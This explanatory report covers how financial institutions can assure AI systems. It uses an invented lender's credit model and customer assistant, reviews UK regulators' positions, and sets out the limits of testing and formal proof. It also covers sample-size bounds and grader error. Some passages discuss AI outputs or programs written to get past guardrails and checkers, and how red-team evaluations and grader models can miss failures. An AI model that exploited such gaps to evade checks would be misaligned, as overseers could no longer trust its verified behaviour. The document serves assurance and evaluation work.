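# Assurance that AI in financial institutions is ethical and unbiased, and the limits of proving that it will not fail

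## What assurance means and why financial institutions are asked for it

Banks, lenders and insurers use artificial intelligence (AI) to decide who gets a loan, price insurance, look for fraud and answer customers' questions. Regulators, members of parliament and the institutions' own directors want to know whether these systems do what they should. Most of these people could not check the systems alone, so they want assurance. Assurance is justified confidence, given to someone who did not build a system, that a stated claim about it is true.

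In assurance, a claim is a statement about a named system, in a named use and period, that evidence could support or refute. "In 2026 the credit model approved nobody under 18" is a claim because a single record could prove it wrong. Much of the work of assurance is turning statements like "Our AI is ethical", which no test result would count against, into claims of this kind.

The example throughout is an invented lender with two AI systems. A credit model decides 200,000 loan applications a year. An assistant, which runs on a language model (an AI system trained to produce text), has 2 million conversations a year with customers about matters such as fees and missed payments.

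### The vocabulary of checking

Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification. The lender's specification might require the credit model to reject anyone whose repayments would exceed 40% of monthly income, and an engineer can verify this by testing the model on made-up applications above and below that limit. Validation means checking that a system serves its intended purpose in its real setting, such as whether the customers the model approves repay their loans. A system can pass one check and fail the other. If the specification leaves out rent, the model can apply the 40% rule without error and still lend to people who cannot afford the loan. Verification will not reveal this mistake, because it only checks the model against the specification.

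In an audit, someone independent of those who built or run a system examines it against stated criteria. For example, an outside firm could audit a lender's model by drawing 500 of last year's loan refusals and comparing each with the lender's written lending policy. If the model's developers make the same comparison, they are testing their own work, which is useful but isn't an audit.

Accountants and other assurance practitioners distinguish between limited and reasonable assurance. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, mostly asking questions and looking for figures that seem out of place, and words the conclusion negatively, saying that nothing came to their attention to suggest that, for example, a lender's reported approval rates are wrong. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers more evidence, perhaps by recomputing the approval rates from the original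 application records, and words the conclusion positively, saying that in their opinion the rates are right. Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, and it covers only the claim under examination. An accountant could therefore properly give reasonable assurance that a model's approval rates are reported correctly even if the model discriminates.

### Three kinds of system

How hard assurance is depends on what the system does. A credit-scoring model is relatively easy to assure. It takes a fixed list of facts about an applicant, such as income, debts and past missed payments, and estimates the chance that the applicant will not repay. The lender can later check these estimates against what happened to the loans it made. If the model gave 10,000 borrowers a 3% chance of default, about 300 of them should default, and in a year or two the lender can count how many did. But the lender never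 learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

The assistant's replies have no later outcome, like repayment, that settles whether they were good. A customer can type anything, the assistant can reply in countless ways, many of them acceptable, and the same question may get different answers on different days. Somebody has to read an explanation of a late fee and judge whether it was correct, clear and suitable for a worried customer, and two careful readers may disagree. At five minutes a conversation, reading all 2 million would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's full-time work for nearly a hundred people. In practice the lender will read a sample or have another AI system do the reading. If it uses another system, it also needs to know how well that system spots mistakes.

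An agent is an AI system that takes actions. The lender has none yet, but its assistant would become one if the lender let it move payment dates, waive fees or change a customer's address. The tester would still face all the difficulties of judging text, and would also have to check a chain of steps in which each action alters the accounts and records that the next one relies on. Small error rates build up along the chain, so an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with errors independent of one another, completes a ten-step task without error only about 90% of the time. Testing also requires a realistic copy of the lender's systems, because testing on live accounts puts customers at risk. Some of an agent's mistakes, such as a wrong payment, may be impossible to reverse, whereas the lender can usually correct a wrong sentence.

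Financial firms in the UK already use AI agents, mostly under close control. The Bank of England ran the survey *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full survey had deployed agents, but only 2% had agents that start and finish actions with little real-time human involvement. 46% had agents that act within predefined rules. Automated customer communication, the use closest to the lender's assistant, stood at 16%. No more than 9% used agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, or planned to within a year.

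### Three things the lender has to show

People who ask for "responsible" or "ethical" AI tend to combine three requests that each need their own evidence. They want to know that the system works as intended, that it is unbiased, and that it respects the values behind the rules.

A system works as intended if it does its job. The credit model should predict repayment well enough to lend on, and the assistant should give customers correct answers.

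Bias concerns how the system treats different people, especially members of protected groups, who share a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. Good overall performance does not rule out bias, because a credit model could predict repayment very well across all 200,000 applications and still turn down creditworthy applicants from one ethnic group twice as often as those from another. "Unbiased" is not a claim in the sense given above until somebody specifies which gap to measure, between which groups, and how large a gap would be too large.

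The values behind the rules are the hardest of the three to pin down. Suppose a rule requires the lender to tell customers who fall behind about free debt advice, so that they get help before the debt grows. An assistant that puts the notice at the bottom of a 900-word message complies with the wording, but few customers will read that far. If the lender set out to do only the minimum the rule required, the assistant even works as intended, and it may well be unbiased too, since it treats all customers the same way. A checker who looked only for the notice would pass it. To judge whether the assistant serves the rule's purpose, the checker needs a statement of that purpose and some way of finding out whether customers understood the notice.

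### Who is asking, and why

In the UK, the most pointed request came from Parliament, in *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published on 20 January 2026 by the Treasury Committee, the MPs who scrutinise the finance ministry and the financial regulators. The MPs said that more than 75% of UK financial firms were using AI. They accused the authorities of taking a "wait and see" approach and said this exposed the public and the financial system to potential serious harm. Adoption has probably risen since. DIGIT reports that 86% of the 196 firms that responded to the later survey used AI, although the regulators caution that the mix of firms differs from survey to survey.

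The Committee's interest in assurance comes from the way the UK regulates AI in finance. No UK law deals specifically with it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers) rely on existing, principles-based rules. One set, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, makes individual executives answerable for their part of the business. The regulators can act against an executive who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach there.

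It is unclear what counts as reasonable steps when the breach came from a model the executive cannot understand. She might have read a validation report, commissioned an audit, or just asked the developers whether they were happy with the model. The Committee therefore asked for guidance on the level of assurance the FCA expects of senior managers.

The Treasury Committee published the replies on 16 April in *AI in financial services* (2026). The Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA all rejected the "wait and see" label, as Wiles reported in *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026). All three argued that existing rules already cover AI. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026), the Treasury said that firms must already manage the risks that any technology they use poses to consumers and financial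 stability.

In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden agreed with the MPs that AI's effects would be broad and long-lasting, and disputed only their charge that the Bank was waiting to act. She could point to the scenario analysis and simulations already under way, which Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) describes. They include a study with foreign counterparts of whether AI trading agents might all sell at once and deepen a crash.

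The FCA defended its approach, saying it "has steered away from traditional methods of rules and guidance" because the technology changes so fast (quoted in Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks*). But it agreed to give firms examples of good practice.

This responds reasonably well to the charge of idleness, but less well to the question about senior managers. An executive at the lender will not learn from simulations of a market panic how much evidence she needs before she lets a credit model decide 200,000 applications. Examples of good practice might help her more, but they show what some firm did, and she needs to know whether doing less would have been acceptable.

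The FCA published the promised examples on 19 October in *AI in financial services* (2026), which draws on the regulator's supervision, its contacts with industry and its schemes for testing AI products. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects. On 24 November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for firms and technology providers that want to use agents. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) highlighted the FCA's reminder that regulatory obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. If Rundle is right, UK executives will have to answer for an AI system's failures without knowing how much checking would count as enough.

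Financial institutions also ask their suppliers for assurance. Suppose the lender, like many firms, rents the language model behind its assistant from a technology company. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports from the Bank and FCA survey that outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems firms rated most important, up from 35% in 2024. Only 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of third-party systems, against 77% for systems they had built themselves, and 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts. Those assurances may well be true, but the lender's executive has to vouch to the regulator for a system based on what its seller says, and a contract mostly settles who pays if the seller is wrong.

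The Committee had pressed the Treasury to bring the big technology suppliers under direct oversight, and the Treasury has now designated the UK or European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as "critical third parties". Wraight notes that the oversight is limited to resilience, and that firms remain responsible for their own checks on suppliers. The regime should make the lender's assistant less likely to go down because of a data centre failure, but it does not cover whether the assistant quotes the right fee.

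Firms' evidence about their own use of AI also has gaps. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 94% had a firmwide AI policy, set of principles or standard, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems, according to DIGIT. These figures are self-reported, so if anything they probably overstate what firms do. A policy records what a firm intends to do, but an outsider who wants assurance needs to know what the system did. A firm that does not monitor its systems will struggle to provide that information.

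### Finding no failure

Suppose the lender does monitor its assistant. Reviewers read 1,000 conversations, chosen at random from the past year, to check the claim that the assistant states fees correctly. A failure is an output or action that breaks the claim being checked, here any wrong statement about a fee. The reviewers report that they found no failure, but by the time the result reaches the board, the board is told that there is no failure.

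The reviewers' statement covers only the 1,000 conversations they read, but the board's version also covers the 1,999,000 that nobody read, and most directors will assume it covers next year's as well. Reading more conversations and using better tests narrows this gap but cannot close it for systems like these. The gap is large at this sample size. If one conversation in 2,000 contained a wrong fee, the assistant would misinform customers in about 1,000 conversations a year, and a random sample of 1,000 would still miss all of them about 61% of the time.

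## Why neither testing nor proof can show that failure is absent

The lender could read more of its 1,999,000 unread conversations, or it could try to prove mathematically that the assistant never states a wrong fee. Neither method can establish that a system has no failures at all. Nobody can try every input. A proof covers every case at once, and this works for some claims about some systems, including a useful one about credit models. But the computation behind a proof may be impossible or far too slow. A proof also covers only what somebody wrote down, so it can miss failures that arise when the system runs on a physical machine among real customers.

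### Too many inputs to try

Around 1970 the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs in a program but never their absence. The 1,000 error-free conversations did not prove the lender's claim about its assistant, although one wrong fee would have refuted it.

The remark has an exception. If a system has few possible inputs and always gives the same output for the same input, a tester can try every input, and then testing amounts to proof. A model that took three yes-or-no answers would need eight tests. The lender's credit model has far too many possible inputs for this. If it uses 20 facts about an applicant and each can take 100 values, there are 10⁴⁰ possible applications, and a computer testing a billion a second would need more than ten trillion times the age of the universe.

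The assistant is even harder to test exhaustively. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and they commonly have a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. A message of just 50 tokens can therefore take 10²⁵⁰ forms. Vassilev (2025) notes in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that current models accept as much as a library shelf of text in a single prompt, and that the Earth lacks the resources to try every string that would fit. The assistant may also answer the same question differently tomorrow, so a question that has passed a test could still produce a failure later.

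*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) concludes that no finite set of tests can supply the denominator for a probability of failure, because the possible inputs are effectively unbounded. This is true for a general-purpose model across all its possible uses. But the lender can limit the question to its own customers' conversations in a given year, and a random sample of those can be used to estimate how often the assistant fails.

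### No program can check every program

No tool can read the code of any system and always report correctly whether it could ever state a wrong fee. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. Rice's theorem covers every property of what a program does, as opposed to how its code looks, that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no program can decide correctly, for every program, whether that program has it. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable.

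The proof builds on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can predict, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. If a perfect predictor existed, somebody could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite, stopping if the answer is "runs for ever" and running for ever if the answer is "stops". The predictor would be wrong about this program, so a perfect predictor cannot exist.

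Suppose a vendor offers the lender a perfect detector of wrong fees. For any program M and any input to it, we can write a new program that first runs M on that input, showing the customer nothing, and then quotes a wrong fee. The new program quotes a wrong fee exactly when M stops, so running the detector on it would show whether M stops. The detector could therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible. The same construction works for the other properties that Rice's theorem covers, with some suitable behaviour in place of the wrong fee.

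Such programs can appear harmless. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes one that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds an even number that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem when the paper was written. Pérez-Acle ran the program for up to a million steps, and it did not perform the forbidden action.

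Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but it leaves open whether some method works for the one program the lender cares about. For example, anyone can check a program that only ever prints "The late fee is £12". The theorem also assumes that programs can use unlimited time and memory, whereas the credit model always finishes after a fixed number of calculations.

### Checking one network can take too long

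A fixed number of calculations can still be too many to analyse. Suppose the credit model is a neural network, which passes numbers through layers of nodes. Each node adds up its inputs, giving some more weight than others, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs the total if it is positive (on) and zero otherwise (off). If we know which ReLUs are on and which are off, the network reduces to a linear formula that a computer can check quickly. But a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, which is about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

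Most researchers believe that there is no fast alternative to going through the combinations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that finding an input that produces a forbidden output is an NP-complete problem. A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, where "quickly" means that the time does not explode as the problem grows. Here, checking a proposed input just means running the network. An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in the class: a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every other problem in NP, including many scheduling and routing problems for which decades of research have found none.

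Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle is a list of conditions of the form "at least one of a, b and c is true". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c)) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it does not. A ReLU computes the max, and the network adds up the results to count how many conditions hold. Its output can reach the full count exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and deciding whether a solution exists is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found gaps in this proof and repaired them. They also showed that the difficulty arises even with a single layer of ReLUs, but disappears if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit.

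NP-completeness describes the worst case, and ordinary cases may be much easier. Katz and colleagues tried their checking program on 45 prototype networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs. For 42 of them, they proved that in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead, the network never advises that the way is clear. Proving this for one of those situations took about 52,000 case splits in total across the 42 networks, a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. On another property, the program ran out of time for four networks.

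A credit model can be as small as these networks, but a modern language model has billions of weights. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) reports that Bergsträßer and colleagues have shown that checking even simple properties of an idealised transformer, the design behind most language models, is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. No proof in this literature comes close to covering everything the assistant might tell a customer.

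### What somebody wrote down

Any mistake in a specification carries over into a proof based on it. If the lender's 40% repayment rule leaves out rent, a flawless proof that the credit model follows the rule also leaves out rent.

A rule can also mistakenly forbid acceptable behaviour. Katz and colleagues specified that when another aircraft is far away, "clear of conflict" should never be the network's lowest-ranked advice. Thirty-five networks broke this rule, but the team later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks strongly tended to repeat their previous advice. The proof attempt was useful because it exposed a bad rule.

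*CAGE* (2026), a paper on certifying the actions of AI agents, proves that an action can be safe against each of two errors alone and unsafe when both occur. Suppose a lender's agent may refund up to £100 on a standard account and £90 on a basic one, and is about to make a refund recorded as £85 on an account recorded as standard. The true amount may be up to £8 higher, and the account may actually be basic. If only the amount is wrong, the refund is at most £93 on a standard account, and if only the account type is wrong, it is £85 on a basic account. Both are allowed. If both records are wrong, the agent may refund £93 on a basic account, which exceeds the £90 limit even though the lender could have a valid proof of safety against each error alone.

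Proof requires a precise specification, and nobody has one for much of what the lender wants from its assistant. "Explain the late fee clearly to a worried customer" is a reasonable instruction to a human, but no one knows how to write it as a formula.

### The machine and its surroundings

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued in "Program Verification: The Very Idea" that a proof can never guarantee how a running program will behave. A mathematician can prove things about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but a running program is a physical process. Only observation can show whether the chip carries out its instructions as the proof assumes, and observation leaves some uncertainty.

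Computer scientists sent furious letters in response to the article. They complained mainly that Fetzer had attacked a claim no competent person made. They argued that people who verify programs know they are reasoning about a model of the machine, as engineers in every field do, and that the proofs still expose errors and remove doubts. In 1989, Avra Cohn, who had worked on proving the design of the Viper microprocessor correct, made much the same distinction as Fetzer, writing that logic applies to a description of a chip and not to the chip.

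The critics were right that this is no reason to give up on proofs, but they conceded Fetzer's main point in their reply. A board member who hears that a model is "formally verified" may well not know that point, which specialists take for granted.

A proof about a neural network as a mathematical object can fail to hold for the same network running on a computer. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can change the result. In a common number format, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes out as 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes out as 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved that a verification method can be right about the mathematical network and wrong about the running one. They deliberately built networks whose behaviour depended on the machine, and every verification tool they tested gave wrong results on them. In an honestly built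 credit model, the effect should be little more than an occasional applicant falling on the wrong side of a cut-off. The finding matters more where the lender does not control the machine, as with a language model it rents.

An assistant's surroundings include the lender's records and customers. If fees change on 1 April and nobody updates the fee table, the assistant will give every customer the wrong fee, even if it has been proven to quote the table correctly.

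### What the recent theorems prove

Since mid-2025, several papers have combined these older results to claim broadly that nobody can verify that an AI system is safe, or "aligned", meaning that it behaves as people intend. These claims rest on much narrower assumptions than the papers' titles suggest. If they held as broadly as the titles imply, assurance for the lender would be pointless.

Several impossibility results concern only a universal checker. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) uses Rice's theorem to show that no program can correctly certify, for every AI agent, whether it counts as artificial general intelligence, which has no bearing on a lender. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) makes a similar argument about safety and extends it to systems that rewrite themselves, claiming that no algorithm can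 determine in general whether a safe system will still be safe after its next change. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that someone can verify one fixed system at one moment. A proof covers only the version it was written for, but the lender decides when its credit model changes and can repeat the proof each time, so it does not need to predict the effects of changes in advance.

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no checking procedure can have all three of these properties: it never passes a bad system, it never rejects a good one, and it finishes in reasonable time. Any two are achievable. Part of the argument rests on the NP-completeness result and on Rice's theorem, although Agarwal concedes that Rice's theorem does not cover real language models, because their inputs and precision are limited.

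The rest of the argument assumes a checker that can only send inputs and look at outputs. In Agarwal's example, a system is acceptable if a hidden threshold is no higher than 0.05, and no finite list of queries can separate every threshold just below that from every one just above. But a checker with access to the system's files can read the threshold. This part of the argument therefore applies much more to the rented assistant, if the supplier lets the lender send messages but not look inside, than to a credit model the lender owns. Even then, the checker can still gather good evidence, although it can't sort systems perfectly. In this example, a cautious checker must reject a range of good systems covering at least 5% of the scale after 9 queries, but that minimum falls to 0.05% after 999.

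Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, claims that verifying safety is coNP-complete, which makes it comparable in difficulty to the ReLU problem, and that safe systems take up zero volume in the space of possible systems. The first result assumes a system flexible enough to produce any pattern of yes-or-no answers on a large set of inputs, and requires it to be safe on every input. Like NP-completeness, it describes the hardest cases. The second result proves little, because developers do not choose systems at random, and a set with zero volume can still have members that are easy to find. Whole numbers, for example, are easy to find even though they take up zero length on the number line.

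Vassilev's argument is the weakest. He adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved, and concludes that some forbidden prompts will get past any guardrail (a filter that blocks unacceptable messages). But the unprovable truths in his proof are about the length of the shortest program that could print a given prompt, not about whether the prompt is acceptable. A guardrail that blocked every message would be useless, yet nothing forbidden would get past it, no matter what could be proved about program lengths.

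Pérez-Acle, the most careful about scope, considers an AI system that writes programs and a gatekeeper that must approve each one before it runs. For a rule of the form "never do this", watching a program run will eventually expose any violation, but no set of checkable evidence can prove every safe program safe. For "always answer eventually", evidence can neither confirm every compliant program nor expose every violating one. A time limit makes all these questions decidable, but a checker that is always right must, in the worst case, take about as long as running the program. The difficulty comes from programs written to defeat the checker. In his sample of 2.2 million randomly generated programs, 1.6% were unsafe, and a test lasting 128 steps or more caught all of them.

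None of this applies to the credit model, which does not write programs. It would matter if the lender turned its assistant into an agent that wrote and ran its own code. Pérez-Acle's solution is for the gatekeeper to use a checkable list that includes every action it must allow and none that it must refuse, rather than try to judge everything. The lender could let its agent choose from a short list of permitted actions, such as moving a payment date by up to 14 days, and reject anything else without reading it.

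Großmann, who reviews several of these results, accepts that they describe worst cases and do not show that every restricted system is hard to verify. He adds that the worst case is the relevant one when somebody asks for a general guarantee. That seems correct, so the results count against giving any lender a certificate that reads "Our AI is safe", but not against narrower claims.

### A proof that succeeds

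The best reply to the impossibility results is that they concern arbitrary systems, and nobody has to build one. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) point out that an ordinary neural network always stops and accepts inputs of a fixed size, so questions about it are decidable in principle. Since trying every input would take too long, they recommend building systems from parts with proven properties, or adding a filter that replaces any output that breaks a written rule. Gumbau Mezquita objects that this settles the question for only one finite system at a time, but that is enough for a lender with one credit model and one assistant.

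The lender could put such a filter on its assistant. Before a customer sees a message, the filter would check every sum of money in it against the current fee table. If any sum is missing from the table, the filter would send a link to the table instead of the message. An engineer could prove that no amount outside the table ever reaches a customer. But the assistant could still quote the £25 fee for a returned payment to someone who asked about the £12 late fee, because both are in the table. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that writing the rule is the hard part.

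Other guarantees hold only under a condition that may rarely be met. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes machine-checked certificates for systems built around language models, including one for how sensitive a system's numerical representation of a text is to edits. The mathematics is sound, but customers tend to write short messages, and the condition this certificate requires held for only 20–30% of short adversarial queries, compared with 98–100% of long paragraphs.

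Credit models offer a cleaner success. Suppose the lender wants to prove that an applicant's score never falls when income rises and all else is equal. Take a tiny network with two inputs, income *i* and existing debt *d*, both in thousands of pounds, and two ReLU nodes:

h₁ = max(0, 2i − d)

h₂ = max(0, i − 40)

score = 500 + 3h₁ − 2h₂

Each node is either on or off, which gives four cases to check.

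| Nodes that are on | When this happens | Effect of an extra £1,000 of income |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Debt at least twice income; income up to £40,000 | No change |
| h₁ only | Debt below twice income; income up to £40,000 | Score rises by 6 |
| Both | Debt below twice income; income above £40,000 | Score rises by 4 |
| h₂ only | Debt at least twice income; income above £40,000 | Score falls by 2 |

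The last case refutes the claim, because someone with debts of £120,000 scores 480 on an income of £50,000 but 470 on £55,000. If few applicants have such large debts, a test on ordinary applications could easily miss this.

The lender can repair the model by replacing the −2 with a positive weight or zero. Both nodes then rise or stay level as income rises, and the score adds them with no minus sign, so the score cannot fall. The same argument works for a network of any size, as long as no weight on any path from income to the score is negative. Alternatively, the lender could keep the weights and, before scoring, turn away every applicant whose debts exceed twice their income. The claim is then true of every remaining application.

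For a larger network without this built-in protection, the lender could adapt a method that Katz and colleagues devised for a different property. An engineer takes two copies of the network, gives both the same applicant except for a higher income in the second, and has a solver check whether the second score can ever be lower. The solver either proves that it cannot or returns a pair of applicants for whom it is lower. The second copy doubles the number of ReLUs, and Katz and colleagues completed their two-copy proofs only on small networks, so it is usually better to build the property in from the start.

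The finished proof is useful, but it does not show that the model treats ethnic groups alike or predicts repayment. A model that gave every applicant the same score would pass, since a constant score never falls. The proof also covers only the score, not the decision, so a separate fraud rule that flags unusually high incomes could still get the better-paid applicant refused. If the model also uses the ratio of debt to income, the "all else equal" condition in the specification has to state that this ratio changes with income. And if the lender's software mistakes a monthly income for an annual one, the proof will still hold, but the score will be based on the wrong income.

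### Claims with limits

The lender can still make true and useful claims if it states their limits. For the credit model, it might write: "For every application with debts of no more than twice income, version 4 of the model never gives a lower score for a higher income, all else equal." The claim specifies the version because the proof covers only version 4, and it includes the debt limit because it would be false without it. An engineer would still have to test whether the running software matches the model in the proof.

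Nobody can prove how the assistant will answer, so the lender has to make a different kind of claim about it, one that names a use, a period and a failure rate. Reviewers found no wrong fee in 1,000 conversations, so the lender could write, "In the past year, when answering our customers' questions, the assistant stated a wrong fee in at most 0.3% of conversations, with 95% confidence." The 0.3% follows from the size of the sample. The use matters because the reviewers read only this lender's conversations, and the period matters because fees, customers and the supplier's model all change.

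At a rate of 0.3%, 2 million conversations a year could leave up to 6,000 customers misinformed. Given this figure, a director can decide whether the risk is tolerable and pay for a larger sample if it is not.

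## How much testing supports how strong a claim

The lender's 1,000 clean conversations put an upper bound of 0.3% on the assistant's rate of wrong fees. An upper bound is the highest failure rate still compatible with the test results at a stated confidence. Doubling the number of clean tests halves the bound, so the lender can calculate in advance how many tests a claim needs. Whether the bound applies depends on who wrote the tests, who graded them and what has changed since.

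### The rule of three

Suppose the assistant states a wrong fee in a fraction *p* of conversations. A conversation chosen at random is free of wrong fees with probability 1 − *p*, and if the tests are independent of one another, *n* of them are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, we look for the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

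Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is approximately −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If the testers find one failure, we look instead for the value of *p* at which they would find at most one only 5% of the time. That adds a term for exactly one failure:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

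The solution is about 4.7/*n*. With two failures it is about 6.3/*n*. The table gives rounded figures at 95% confidence.

| Upper bound wanted | Tests needed, no failures | Tests needed, one failure | Tests needed, two failures | Wrong fees this rate allows in 2 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 | 200 |
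| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million | 2 |

After 3,000 clean conversations, the lender can claim a wrong-fee rate of at most 0.1%, which would still allow up to 2,000 wrong fees a year. Reading those conversations takes 250 hours at five minutes each. Reading the number in the bottom row would take 250,000 hours, and the assistant doesn't have that many conversations in a year.

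One failure in 3,000 raises the bound to 0.16%. A lender that then reads another 1,700 conversations, and claims 0.1% if it finds no more failures, gives the assistant a second chance to pass. Under this plan, an assistant with a true failure rate of 0.1% would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. The lender therefore has to choose its stopping point before it sees any results.

Evaluators of language models often skip these calculations. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for them, says that the field mostly reports scores without error bars. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight widely used sets of test questions. The largest had 2,100 questions, too few to support a bound of 1 in 1,000 even if every answer was acceptable. In nine AI developers' safety disclosures, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number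 of harmful answers and the exact number of tests. Kaur's conclusion is still more favourable to testing than these findings suggest, because a bound of 1 in 100 takes only 299 tests if every answer is acceptable, and seven of the eight sets are large enough for that.

A small test that finds no errors can still meet a loose standard. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) tested an evaluation procedure for false alarms and found none in 20 components. The upper bound on the false-alarm rate was 13.9%, which was within the 20% tolerance set in advance. The same result would have failed with a 10% tolerance.

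### Customers who barely appear in the sample

Suppose customers in financial difficulty account for 2% of conversations. A random sample of 3,000 conversations will include about 60 of theirs. If none of those 60 contains a wrong fee, the upper bound on the error rate for this group is about 5%. These customers have 40,000 conversations a year, so nearly 2,000 of those conversations could contain a wrong fee. Even with an overall bound of 0.1%, almost all the wrong fees could therefore fall on the customers least able to afford them.

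Bounds also widen in published evaluations when there are fewer cases. In *PresenceBench* (2026), which studies how language models adapt to a user's state, human raters found 13 safety failures in 360 cases, or 3.6%, with a 95% interval from 1.9% to 6.1%. For one of the models, they found 3 in 90, or 3.3%, with a wider interval from 0.7% to 9.4%.

The remedy is stratified sampling, in which the lender divides customers into groups and samples each separately. If it draws 3,000 conversations from customers in difficulty and finds no wrong fee, it can claim an upper bound of 0.1% on the rate of wrong fees for that group. A simple random sample would need 150,000 conversations to include 3,000 from these customers.

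Pooling a stratified sample carelessly can give a misleading result. Suppose the lender also reads 3,000 conversations with other customers, all clean. Applying the rule of three to all 6,000 gives a bound of 0.05%, which is wrong because half the sample came from 2% of the conversations. Only 3,000 tests cover the other 98%, so the overall bound stays at about 0.1%.

Checking many groups costs more again. If the lender calculates a 95% bound for each of 20 groups, it should not be surprised if one of them is wrong. For 95% confidence that all 20 hold at once, it can test each group at 99.75%, which takes about 6,000 clean conversations per group. (Comparing groups with each other needs a different calculation and usually larger samples.)

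### Graders that miss failures

To save 250 hours of reading, the lender might have a second language model grade the conversations. Suppose this grader misses 30% of wrong fees, so it detects them at a rate of 0.7*p*. If it detects none in 3,000 conversations, the lender can conclude that 0.7*p* is at most 0.1%. The bound on *p* is then about 0.14%, or nearly 2,900 wrong fees a year. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) builds this kind of correction into the pass mark. With this grader, and no false alarms, the lender would have to show that the rate of detected wrong fees is at most 0.07% before it could claim that *p* is at most 0.1%. That would take about 4,300 conversations with no wrong fees detected.

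The 30% is an estimate, which the lender can only get by giving the grader conversations known to contain wrong fees. If the grader catches 70 out of 100, its true catch rate could be as low as 62%, which raises the bound to 0.16%. If it catches 7 out of 10, its true catch rate could be as low as 39%, which raises the bound to 0.25%. Each bound combines two 95% statements, so the confidence in the result is only guaranteed to be 90%. Real wrong fees are rare, so most of the known ones will be errors that staff planted, and those may be easier to spot than real ones.

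Graders also raise false alarms. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for both kinds of mistake with a formula from medical screening:

true share correct = (share passed + *b* − 1) / (*a* + *b* − 1)

Here *a* is the share of correct answers that the grader passes, and *b* is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. In the paper's example, *a* is 90% and *b* is 70%, so if the grader passes 60% of all answers, only 50% of all answers are correct.

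This works well when failures are common, but the lender's failures are rare. A grader with those error rates would flag about 300 of 3,000 conversations even if every fee in them were right. The correction is also too imprecise for a claim about tenths of a percent. In one case that Lee and colleagues plot, it took about 200 human-labelled answers to narrow the interval to ten percentage points. It is better for people to read the 300 flagged conversations. That takes a tenth of the time needed to read all 3,000, removes the false alarms, and leaves only the missed failures to allow for.

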